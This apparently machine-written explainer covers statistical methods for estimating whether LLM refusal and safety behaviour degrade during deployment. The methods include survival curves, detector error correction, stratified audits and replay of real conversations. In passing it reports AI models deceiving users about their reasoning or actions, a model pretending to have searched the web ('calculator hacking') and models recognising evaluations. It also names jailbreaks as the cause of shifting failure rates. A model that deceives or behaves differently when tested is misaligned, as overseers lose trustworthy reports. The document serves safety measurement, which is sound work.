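# Estimating how fast AI safety training and refusal behaviour degrade during deployment

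## What can degrade, and what an estimate of its speed has to state

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a vast body of writing, some of which explains how to commit crimes. Developers therefore put the model through safety training before release, using ratings from people and other AI models to steer it away from certain kinds of answer. A refusal is a reply that turns down a harmful request. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call the things a model learns to avoid "restricted behaviors" and define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a restricted request by submitting the request in a modified form.

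Refusal is a matter of probability. Chat software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can meet a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. The basic quantity is the failure probability p, the probability that a model complies with a request it should refuse:

p = P(model complies | request it should refuse)

If a model complies with 3 of 1,000 such requests, the estimate of p is 0.003, or 0.3%. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, writes p as a function of the model, the prompt and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. A model therefore has a separate failure probability for each combination of prompt and temperature, and any overall figure is an average over some set of these combinations.

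Developers, customers and regulators have reason to ask whether p changes after release and, if it rises, how fast.

### Four things that look like wear

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Answering a request reads the file without changing it, so the billionth request is processed with the same weights as the first. A model with fixed weights and settings therefore does not wear out with use. Broadwater's test method takes its name from the stress testing of electronic parts, which do wear out, but Broadwater says the method assumes no such wear in the model. A company may collect conversations and later train the model on them, but in that case the retraining changes the weights.

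If the weights, settings and input stay the same, so does p. What people call degradation must therefore come from something else, and there are four candidates. Each has its own clock, meaning the quantity against which the decline is measured.

The conversation may grow longer. A chat model receives the whole exchange so far as its input, so by the fiftieth message it is responding to a very different text from the one it saw at the first. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) uses the word "degrade" in this sense: as the back-and-forth grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The post's example is a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. The clock here is the number of turns, and a fresh conversation sets it back to zero unless the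 product carries notes over from earlier chats. (How strong the effect is, and in which models, is the matter of "Long conversations, measured as time to first failure".)

The provider may change the model or its settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, lists several routes: providers update models under unchanged names, businesses fine-tune them (train them further) for special tasks, and operators shorten or switch off the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The name a customer types may only point to another model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for instance, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". It is more natural to measure change per update than per month, because p should stay flat between updates and can jump in either direction at each one. OpenAI has also described updates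 meant to make ChatGPT better at noticing risk that builds up over time. A smooth monthly rate fits these jumps badly, and an outsider may not know when the updates happened (see "Testing the same commercial model months apart").

Attackers and ordinary users may change. People share jailbreaks that work, which shifts the traffic mix (the proportions of different kinds of request that reach the model). Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of plainly worded harmful requests and on 10% of jailbreaks. If jailbreaks make up 1% of harmful requests, the average failure probability is about 0.2%. If their share grows to 5%, the average triples to about 0.6%, even though the model treats each request as before. This change is usually tracked over calendar time, though hours of attacker effort may be a better measure.

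Finally, even when the failure probability per query is constant, serving more queries makes at least one failure more likely. If each request fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3%, that is 26% for 100 requests and 95% for 1,000. If a safety team has seen no failures in the first week and a dozen by the end of the year, the cause may be only that the model has served more queries, with no degradation per query.

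All four can happen at once in a deployed product. In a single month, users might hold longer conversations, the provider might ship two updates, a new jailbreak might circulate, and traffic might grow by 10%. A figure such as "refusal falls 2% a month" combines their effects, so it may not hold the next month or apply to another product.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics developed largely in medicine and engineering, provides the tools for measuring the time until something fails. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) introduces it using cancer patients. The same approach applies directly to refusals, with a conversation, a prompt or a whole system in place of the patient and the first failure in place of death or relapse.

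The hazard is the probability of a first failure at a given step, given that none has occurred before it. With T for the step of the first failure:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The survival curve is the share with no failure yet, plotted against the clock. It is the product of the chances of getting through each step:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose a user keeps pressing for something the model should refuse in each of 200 conversations. The model complies in the first turn of 10 conversations, so h(1) is 10/200, or 5%. It complies in the second turn of 19 of the remaining 190, so h(2) is 19/190, or 10%. Survival after two turns is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, which matches the 171 of 200 conversations in which the model has not complied.

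Now suppose that 71 of those 171 users log off before the third turn, so nobody can know whether the model would have given in to them on that turn. Their conversations are censored, which means that observation ended before any failure and gives only a lower bound on the time to failure, T. If a conversation ends after turn c without a failure, we record T > c. Censoring also occurs when a test has a fixed length. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which uses this step-by-step definition of hazard for AI agents, treats a run that reaches its limit of 20 steps without the event as censored at 20.

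Counting censored conversations as successes or throwing them out biases the survival estimate. Suppose 10 of the 100 conversations that reach a third turn fail there, bringing total failures to 39. Counting the 71 conversations whose users left as permanent successes gives a survival of 161/200, or 80.5%, while throwing them out gives 90/129, or 69.8%. The standard Kaplan-Meier method includes each conversation only for the turns in which it was observed, so h(3) is 10/100 and survival is 0.855 × 0.90, or 77%.

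That figure assumes that those who drop out are as likely to fail later as those who stay, which Clark and colleagues call noninformative censoring. This is doubtful in chat data. A user who leaves after two refusals may never have gone on to push hard. If so, the conversations that continue are the dangerous ones, and the estimate of 77% is too pessimistic for the full 200. If a provider suspends the most persistent abusers, the estimate is biased towards being too optimistic.

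### When there is a half-life

If the hazard is the same at every step, the survival curve is S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ. This is an exponential fall, the pattern of radioactive decay, and it has a half-life:

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h)

A constant hazard of 5% per turn gives a half-life of 13.5 turns, so half of the conversations are still clean after 13.5 turns, a quarter after 27 and an eighth after about 40. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that when the hazard is constant, the half-life is also the median *remaining* lifetime from any starting point. No other survival curve has this property. With a constant hazard, a conversation that has held for 30 turns is as likely to last another 13.5 as a new one is to last 13.5.

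Finding that half of all conversations have failed by turn 10 does not establish a half-life of 10 turns. The table compares three curves from the standard Weibull family that all pass through 50% at turn 10. In this family, an extra parameter, k, determines whether the hazard falls, stays level or rises. With the median at turn 10, the formula is S(t) = 0.5 raised to the power (t/10)ᵏ.

| Hazard over the conversation | Failed by turn 1 | Clean at turn 10 | Clean at turn 20 | Turns needed to go from 50% to 25% |
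|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 16% | 50% | 35% | 22 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 7% | 50% | 25% | 10 |
| Rising (k = 2) | 0.7% | 50% | 6% | 4 |

Only the curve with a constant hazard has a half-life; the other two have a median, but no single number describes how fast they fall. The difference matters most in the first turn and far beyond the last turn tested, where people often want a prediction.

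Ord himself studied how often AI agents succeed at long tasks, measuring time by how long a human would need for the task. He offered a constant hazard as the simplest model that fitted. In February 2026 he abandoned it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting from new Weibull fits by Gus Hamilton that the hazard probably falls as a task proceeds.

People can also apply the term to the refusal rate itself, 1 − p, as it changes over months. Suppose the refusal rate drops from 99% to 98% in a month. The failure probability p has doubled, from 1% to 2%, but if the refusal rate kept shrinking by the same proportion each month, it would take 68 months, nearly six years, to halve. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the decline look much more alarming. For rare failures, the change in p is usually more informative.

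### What data can determine

More data of the same kind cannot answer some questions about how fast behaviour degrades. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely.

The simplest failure of identifiability occurs when the data determine only the product of two unknowns. A rectangular room with an area of 12 square metres could measure 3 by 4, 2 by 6, or infinitely many other combinations, and measuring the area to the nearest square millimetre would not show which. Measuring one wall would. An outside assumption can also help. If the builder says that one side is between 2 and 3 metres, the other must be between 4 and 6, which may be precise enough. A weekly count of flagged conversations is also a product of unknowns, as the next section explains.

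A larger sample reduces noise but does not resolve non-identifiability. A confidence interval measures only the remaining noise, so it can be very narrow around an estimate of the wrong quantity.

The shape of the hazard can be unidentifiable in the same way. If half of all conversations carry a constant hazard of 20% per turn and the other half a constant 1%, the average hazard in the first turn is 10.5%. By the tenth turn, most of the high-hazard conversations have already failed, so the average among the survivors is down to 3.4%. In a plot of the pooled data, models would appear to become safer as a conversation goes on, even though the hazard stayed constant within every conversation. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, analyses this problem for the agent data that Ord discussed. Within a standard model of such mixtures, a sufficiently gradual success curve is compatible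 with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, so the curve alone supports neither Ord's earlier conclusion nor his later one. Zhao proposes running each task more than once and measuring how often two runs both succeed, which separates the cases if the runs are independent given the task. For refusal, the equivalent test would be to replay the same conversation several times.

### What a claimed rate must state

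A usable estimate might read: "For conversations that open with a request from this list, with this model version and these settings, the hazard is a constant 5% per turn over the first 20 turns. A failure is any on-topic answer, as labelled by two human readers." The wording is clumsy, but each detail in it can change the number.

- The clock, and what stayed fixed while it ran. A rate per turn does not convert into a rate per month without data on how long people talk. The model version, the temperature and the reasoning setting belong here too; Kaplan argues that testers should report the reasoning setting and test safety with reasoning both on and off.

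- The population of requests. A list of plainly worded harmful questions, a set of jailbreaks and a sample of real traffic will give three different values of p for one model. If the population shifted during the measurement, the estimate has to say so.

- The definition of failure. Wei and colleagues sort replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and a reply in gibberish could land among the unclear ones. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which can mean a partial or high-level answer where an older model would have refused outright, and a scheme that recognises only flat refusals could record that change in policy as a decline in safety. It also matters whether the failure belongs to the model or to the whole product, since a separate classifier may block a bad answer before the user sees it.

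- The scorer, meaning the person or program that labels each reply, and how often it errs. Kaplan gives the example of a rate of misaligned answers that goes from 0.4% to 0.9%: without knowing how far apart two measurements of an *unchanged* model would fall, nobody can say whether anything happened. The scorer should also stay the same throughout. Its steady biases then largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison, whereas a switch to a stricter scorer halfway through can look just like a model getting worse.

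- The assumed shape of the curve, and the range over which anyone checked it. "Constant hazard up to turn 20" is a claim that a test can contradict. A half-life of 200 turns computed from the same 20 turns is an extrapolation, and nearly all of it rests on the assumption that the hazard stays constant.

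## A weekly count of flagged conversations, and why it does not fix a decay rate

Suppose a provider's chat model handles 10 million conversations a week, each with a single request. The provider runs a detector, an automatic classifier that flags harmful answers, over every conversation and keeps only the weekly count of flags. Four quantities determine that count.

- The harmful share, a, is the proportion of conversations in which the user asks for something the model should refuse. At 0.1%, there are 10,000 of these a week.
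- The failure probability, f, averaged over those requests, is 2%, so the model complies with 200 of them.
- The detector's sensitivity, s, is 0.4. It flags 80 of the 200 failures and misses 120.
- Its false-positive rate, u, is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. It flags about 100 of the remaining 9,999,800 conversations by mistake.

That makes 180 flags. As a share of all conversations, the expected count is

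q = a·f·s + (1 − a·f)·u

The first term counts the real failures that the detector catches, and the second counts the other conversations that it flags by mistake. The total of 180 is close to the true number of failures, 200, only because the 120 missed failures and the 100 false flags nearly cancel.

Twenty-five weeks later the count is 260, with traffic still at 10 million. (Higher traffic alone would have raised the count; see "Repeated sampling, where a constant failure rate looks like decay".) Someone at the provider notices the 44% rise and asks how fast the model's refusals are weakening. At least five different sequences of events could have raised the count from 180 to 260.

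| What changed over the 25 weeks | Real failures in the last week | Real failures flagged | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability doubled, from 2% to 4% | 400 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Harmful share doubled, from 0.1% to 0.2% | 400 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Sensitivity doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| False-positive rate rose, from 0.00001 to 0.000018 | 200 | 80 | 180 | 260 |
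| Failure probability halved, to 1%, while harmful share quadrupled, to 0.4% | 400 | 160 | 100 | 260 |

If the failure probability doubled, it grew by 2.8% a week. If only the harmful share or one of the detector's error rates changed, it stayed the same. In the last row it fell by 2.7% a week, and the count still rose because four times as many people asked for harmful things while the provider made the model only twice as safe. So the count does not even determine whether the failure probability rose, fell or stayed the same. More extreme values than these five would also fit, such as a failure probability of 0.1% if the harmful share had reached 4%.

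Counts of this size typically vary randomly by about 13 to 16 from week to week, so a rise of 80 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Real detectors probably complicate this further, because u is an average over very different conversations. The 9,800 harmful requests that the model refuses each week contain many alarming words. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 98 false flags. An increase in harmful requests would then also increase false flags, even if the detector and the model stayed the same.

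Computer security has long had this problem. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) attributes the outcome of attacks to threats, vulnerabilities and defences together, and notes that the defender's observations contain false positives and false negatives.

### A proof from New York's street trees

The closest formal result concerns damaged street trees and other hazards that New Yorkers report to the city, which has no other record of most of them. If residents of one neighbourhood report fewer hazards, there may be fewer there, or the residents may be less inclined to report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) proves that the number of reported incidents cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

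In their model, incidents occur at a rate Λ. While an incident lasts, reports about it arrive at random at a rate λ, and an incident that ends before anyone reports it leaves no trace. The chance of at least one report on an incident that lasts for a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The city therefore learns of distinct incidents at the rate

Λ′ = Λ × (1 − the average of e^(−λt) over all durations t)

As the observation period grows, the average count per day approaches Λ′, a single number that depends on both the incident rate and the chance that an incident is reported. Twenty incidents a week with a 50% chance of a report produce the same average count as 12.5 incidents a week with an 80% chance.

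For a language model, incidents become failures, reports become flags, and s replaces the chance of being reported. The provider has a harder problem than the city in the proof, because its incident rate is already a product of two unknowns, a and f, and some flags are false.

Liu and colleagues also offer a solution that uses duplicate reports. The first report establishes that the incident exists, and the number of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily people report that kind of incident. They estimate λ by dividing the total number of later reports by the total time over which those reports could have come in. Applying this method to more than 100,000 reports in New York, they found that residents reported comparable incidents about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. The basic version of the method assumes that repeat reports arrive independently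 and at a steady rate.

A provider could do something similar with a second source of reports, such as user complaints. Suppose that in the last week, reviewers confirm 160 failures among the detector's flags and 80 among the complaints, with 32 failures in both groups. The detector thus caught 32 of the 80 failures that users reported, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of the failures that nobody complained about, there were 160/0.4, or 400, in total. That assumption may not hold, because users and detectors may both tend to pick up the most blatant cases, which would make the overlap larger and the estimated total too low. With an overlap of 64, the same calculation would give 200. Running the same detector twice would not provide a useful second source, since it would mostly repeat its own mistakes.

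### Measuring the detector's errors

The easiest first step is to have people read the flagged conversations. At 260 a week, this would take perhaps a few days. If the reviewers find 160 real failures and 100 false alarms, the false-positive rate is 100 in roughly 10 million, because nearly all the traffic is free of failures. This result would rule out the possibility that only the false-positive rate rose, since the reviewers would then have found 80 real failures. The reviewers would still not see the failures that the detector missed.

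The provider can estimate the detector's sensitivity, s, by planting known failures. Suppose it runs the detector on 500 conversations in which a model complied with a harmful request. If the detector flags 200, its sensitivity is 40%, give or take about 4 percentage points. This estimate applies to real failures only if they are as hard to catch as the planted ones. Planting conversations that the detector flagged last month would make the estimate too high, because the detector has already shown it can catch them. The estimate also becomes outdated as attackers change their methods (see "Ten months of jailbreak prompts against a fixed detector").

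Once s and u are known, the provider can solve the formula for the share of conversations that contain a real failure:

a·f = (q − u)/(s − u)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. In the last week of the example, q is 0.000026. Subtracting 0.00001 and dividing by 0.39999 gives 0.00004, or 400 failures in 10 million conversations.

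The correction recovers only the product a·f. It shows that real failures doubled from 200 to 400, so the detector's behaviour can't be the only thing that changed. But the failure probability may still have doubled, stayed the same or halved.

It also needs a reasonably good detector. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires s to exceed u, meaning that the detector does better than random guessing. As s approaches u, the denominator shrinks and small errors in either rate change the answer a lot, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes. A confidence interval should therefore include the uncertainty in s and u as well as in the count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval and a way to allocate the human labels to shorten it.

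When failures are rare, most of the error in the count comes from the false-positive rate, u. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures how often people view content that breaks its rules. The paper points out that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the measured violations are not real. Missed violations cause a smaller relative error, since a labeller that catches 90% of violations undercounts by 10%. Pinterest's staff therefore treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have labelled the same items again and had experts check the most influential ones.

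Labelled test sets of ordinary size cannot measure a very small u. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews, which GPT-5.4 had sorted into similar and not similar. On a test set of 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever the flagged share fell below 3.2%, the study set the corrected estimate to zero. That is workable when similar pairs are common, but in the hypothetical case a detector with the same false-positive rate would raise about 320,000 false flags a week. Even a test on 10,000 harmless conversations with no false flags would be consistent with a u as high as about 0.0003, more than ten times the entire flagged share. Reading the 260 flags gives a far better estimate of u and takes much less work.

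A judge with low sensitivity can also miss too many defects for its count to be corrected reliably. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitors agents carrying out transactions and found that it caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one setting the judge flagged nothing, and no reweighting of zero flags can recover the true rate. If such a judge flags one case in ten, the correction gives a true rate of anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. The paper presents this range as an order-of-magnitude illustration because its sensitivity figure is the share of defect kinds caught, while the formula requires a rate per turn.

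A provider may also be tempted to measure s and u once and reuse them after each model update. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls the necessary assumption judge invariance: the judge must make the same errors on the new model's output as on the old one's. A new model that fails in subtler ways would break it. (How judge error affects before-and-after comparisons is a topic of "Retraining at known doses, and the smallest drift a test can detect".)

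### Auditing a sample of conversations

A provider can avoid using the detector by having people label a random sample of conversations. This method needs the fewest assumptions. The sample must be random and the labels correct, but the provider doesn't need to know s or u.

An audit would have to cover a very large number of conversations to measure the failure rate. At the starting rates, real failures make up 0.002% of conversations, so an audit of 10,000 would find 0.2 failures on average, and about 82% of such audits would find none. If an audit found none, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about 0.03%, or 3,000 failures a week, which is 15 times the actual 200. Finding 20 failures on average would take an audit of a million conversations. The audit of 10,000 would also find about 10 harmful requests, enough for a rough estimate of a but not for a useful estimate of f.

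AI labelling makes larger samples practical, but the labeller's errors become a problem again. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used samples of about 100,000 conversations. They calculated that an event with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size, but one appearance is far too few to show a trend.

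For this reason, providers usually stratify their audits, which means they sample suspicious conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a risk score places 1% of the hypothetical traffic, 100,000 conversations, in a high-risk group that contains 160 of the 200 failures. Reviewers label 5,000 conversations from this group and 5,000 from the rest. They can expect to find 8 failures in the high-risk group, compared with 0.2 in the simple random audit. Because they label one in 20 conversations from the high-risk group, they multiply the 8 failures by 20, which gives the correct figure of 160.

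The stratified audit is still weak on the 9.9 million low-risk conversations. If they contain 40 failures, the reviewers will almost certainly find none in their sample of 5,000, and that result is compatible with up to about 5,900 failures. The simple random audit had an upper limit of 3,000 for *all* traffic. Stratifying therefore gives a much better estimate of the failures that the risk score can predict, but a looser upper limit on the rest. If the reviewers did find one failure in the low-risk sample, it would count as 1,980 failures and far outweigh the rest of the estimate.

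Pinterest uses the method under better conditions. Each day its system samples items with a probability that depends on views multiplied by a risk score, with a small minimum so that every item can be selected. A language model labels the sample, and the estimate weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.4, depending on the policy. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, so it is hard to say how precise the method would be for failures as rare as one in 50,000.

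In their simulations, weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the score's fourth power gave an interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few improbable items then dominated the estimate. When the risk score became much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% but the average estimate barely moved. An audit weighted by a stale score is therefore less precise but still unbiased, while a raw count of flags becomes biased when the detector goes stale.

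Human checks should follow the same sampling rule. Dobi and colleagues warn that a conveniently assembled test set can misstate the labeller's error rates if those rates vary with risk or popularity, so Pinterest has people check a random subsample of the items it has already drawn. OpenAI also uses risk-based selection, and describes a tool called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful conversations for safety evaluation.

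### Separating the model from its traffic

Corrected counts and audits both estimate a·f, the share of conversations that contain a failure. The provider has to hold the requests fixed to learn whether the model itself has changed.

The developer could measure f by sending its own model the same 5,000 harmful test requests each week, through the same route that customers use, and counting the failures. It would expect 100 failures if f is 2% and 200 if f is 4%, regardless of what the public sends. Dividing the corrected failure share by f then gives the harmful share. Here that is 0.00004/0.04, or 0.1%, so the harmful share did not change. All four unknowns now have values, provided that the model fails on the test requests about as often as on real harmful ones.

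There is evidence that a poorly chosen list of prompts is bad at tracking changes in real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's test results with its models' behaviour in real ChatGPT traffic. One of OpenAI's standard tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the measured rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction in 7 of them. Three of the six misses were ties, because no model had produced any extremist content on the test. The test's failure rates could also mislead. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures involving non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero on Challenging Prompts, but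 only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies in real traffic.

The researchers propose replaying ordinary conversations instead. They draw these at random from recent traffic, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. This method got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases. It also reduces the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use.

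To track one product over time, a provider could replay the same set of conversations every week. Because the requests stay the same, a change in the failure rate beyond chance would have to come from the model, its settings or the grader. The fixed set will gradually become less typical of what users ask, so the replay measures something narrower than an audit does. The replay must also reproduce the live product closely. The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the live system.

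Outsiders have no access to private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates for recent OpenAI models were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates, with much larger errors for behaviour involving tools. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but the hypothetical provider is trying to detect a twofold difference.

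### When only a range is possible

A provider that cannot measure the sensitivity s or the number of harmful requests can still put limits on the failure probability f. Suppose reviewers have read the flagged conversations and confirmed 80 real failures in the first week and 160 in the last. The last week then had at least 160 failures, whatever the value of s. An upper limit requires an assumption about s. If s is between 0.3 and 0.6, the last week had between 267 and 533 failures. If it also had between 8,000 and 20,000 harmful requests, f was between 1.3% and 6.7%. Under the same assumptions, f was between 0.7% and 3.3% in the first week. The ranges overlap, so f may have gone up or down.

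Assumptions about how much a and s changed are more useful here than assumptions about their levels. The number of confirmed failures doubled, so a·f·s doubled. If a and s stayed constant, at whatever values, f doubled too. If instead s changed by a factor of no more than 1.25 in either direction and a by no more than 1.5, and the counts were exact, we would know that f rose, by a factor of between 2/(1.25 × 1.5), or 1.07, and 2 × 1.25 × 1.5, or 3.75. Allowing for chance variation in the counts of 80 and 160 widens the range to roughly 0.8 to 4.9, which again includes 1, or no change.

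A range like this is less satisfying than a rate of 2.8% a week, but it makes the disagreement specific. Anyone who thinks the model has not weakened has to claim that harmful requests or the detector's sensitivity rose by more than the stated limits, or that the counts were due to chance. The provider can check each of these claims.

### OpenAI's estimates from real traffic

OpenAI has published failure rates for live products. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of four successive models. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 Thinking labelled the last reply in each conversation. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 categories.

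| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

The categories show no common trend. The flagged share, q, fell for help with crime and rose for disallowed sexual content, while for hate it rose, fell and rose again. In each category, q depends on users' requests and the grader's errors as well as the model's behaviour. The share for sexual content may have risen because GPT-5.4 complies with sexual requests more readily than GPT-5 did, or because more people are making them.

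Weekly rates also changed while the same model was in service. For the typical category, rates varied more within one model's period than between one model and the next, although the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. Not all of this variation came from users, because OpenAI was also changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) and other settings. A decay rate fitted to a few weeks of these data would therefore have reflected a mixture of changes in user behaviour and in OpenAI's settings.

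Williams and colleagues describe the graders as "previously validated" for OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect but give neither a sensitivity nor a false-positive rate. Even a grader that wrongly flagged only one harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000, which is most of the 15.9 recorded for violent crime under GPT-5.4. To rule out an error rate that high at 95% confidence, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless replies and find no false flags.

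An earlier estimate includes error rates, though it concerns deception, meaning replies that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that a monitor reading the models' written reasoning flagged about 4.8% of replies from the older model o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking, in conversations representative of real use. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor flagged 84% of the deceptive ones (its sensitivity), and 81% of its flags were correct (its precision).

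Precision measured on a test set does not apply to real traffic, because it depends on how common deception is in that set. If half of the test conversations were deceptive, a precision of 81% would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. In real use, however, the monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's replies in total, so the false-positive rate in that traffic, u, must lie between zero and 2.1%. Putting those limits into the Rogan–Gladen formula, with s at 0.84, gives a deception rate between zero and 2.5%.

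The difference between the two models' deception rates is much better determined. If the monitor has the same s and u for both models, the correction puts o3's rate 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points above gpt-5-thinking's, whichever value of u is right. This assumption is judge invariance again, and here it means that the monitor must be equally accurate on both models' reasoning.

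## Repeated sampling, where a constant failure rate looks like decay

Suppose a provider tests a model on 1,000 harmful requests before release and finds no failures. On the first day after release, users send 100,000 similar requests and the model complies with 10 of them. Six months later it complies with 20 a day. If traffic had doubled by then, a model with a constant failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would produce about the same record, even though the rising count looks like a safeguard wearing out.

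If a model fails each request independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, since (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that it handles all n safely. With p at 0.0001, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of showing no failures. A day with 100,000 requests has only a 0.005% chance of having none. The expected number of failures, n × p, is 10 for that day and 20 for a day with 200,000 requests.

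The null hypothesis is that p is constant and only exposure grows. To show degradation, a provider needs evidence that failures *per request* have risen. Suppose traffic stays at 100,000 harmful requests a day. If p is still 1 in 10,000, there is about a 5% chance of 16 or more failures in a day. If p has doubled, the chance is about 84%. One day's count would therefore usually reveal a doubling, provided that the provider knows the true numbers of failures and harmful requests, which are hard to determine.

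The clean test before release is a poor baseline for this comparison. If p never changed and the test and the first day together produced ten failures in 101,000 requests, all ten would occur on the first day about 91% of the time.

### What a clean test can rule out

A clean test does put an upper limit on p. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

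(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the limit is about 0.3%.

At 100,000 harmful requests a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 300 daily failures. The clean test is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 300 failures a day, so it is consistent with both the 10 on the first day and the 20 six months later.

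Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, and a model whose true p is 1 in 10,000 would pass all of them only 5% of the time. A provider that wanted to promise less than one failure a day at this level of traffic would need 300,000 clean trials.

### Sampling the same prompts many times

A tester can get more trials from a short list of prompts by sending each one repeatedly. Broadwater's Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing does this and treats every reply as an independent trial with a fixed failure probability, so it assumes the null hypothesis.

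Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the public benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. A conventional test used three replies per prompt at temperature zero. The stress test used 100 replies at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. An AI judge labelled each reply.

Two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B, scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1 on the conventional test. In the stress test at temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of replies and Gemma in 19.5%. Broadwater converts these rates into about 7,800 and 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, and most of Gemma's were replies that the judge found evasive or partly compliant. Counting only harmful replies, the expected failures are about 1,300 and 5,400 per 100,000 queries.

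Sampling depth can't fully explain the contrast with the conventional scores, though Broadwater attributes it to depth. More replies to the same prompts make an average more precise without pushing it up or down. The scoring scheme gives half a point for an evasive reply, so Gemma's score over 100 replies is about 0.88, compared with 0.978 over three. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that size, so something else probably differed between the two runs, perhaps the scoring. More replies do lower the share of prompts with a perfect record, as they would for any model with a constant p above zero.

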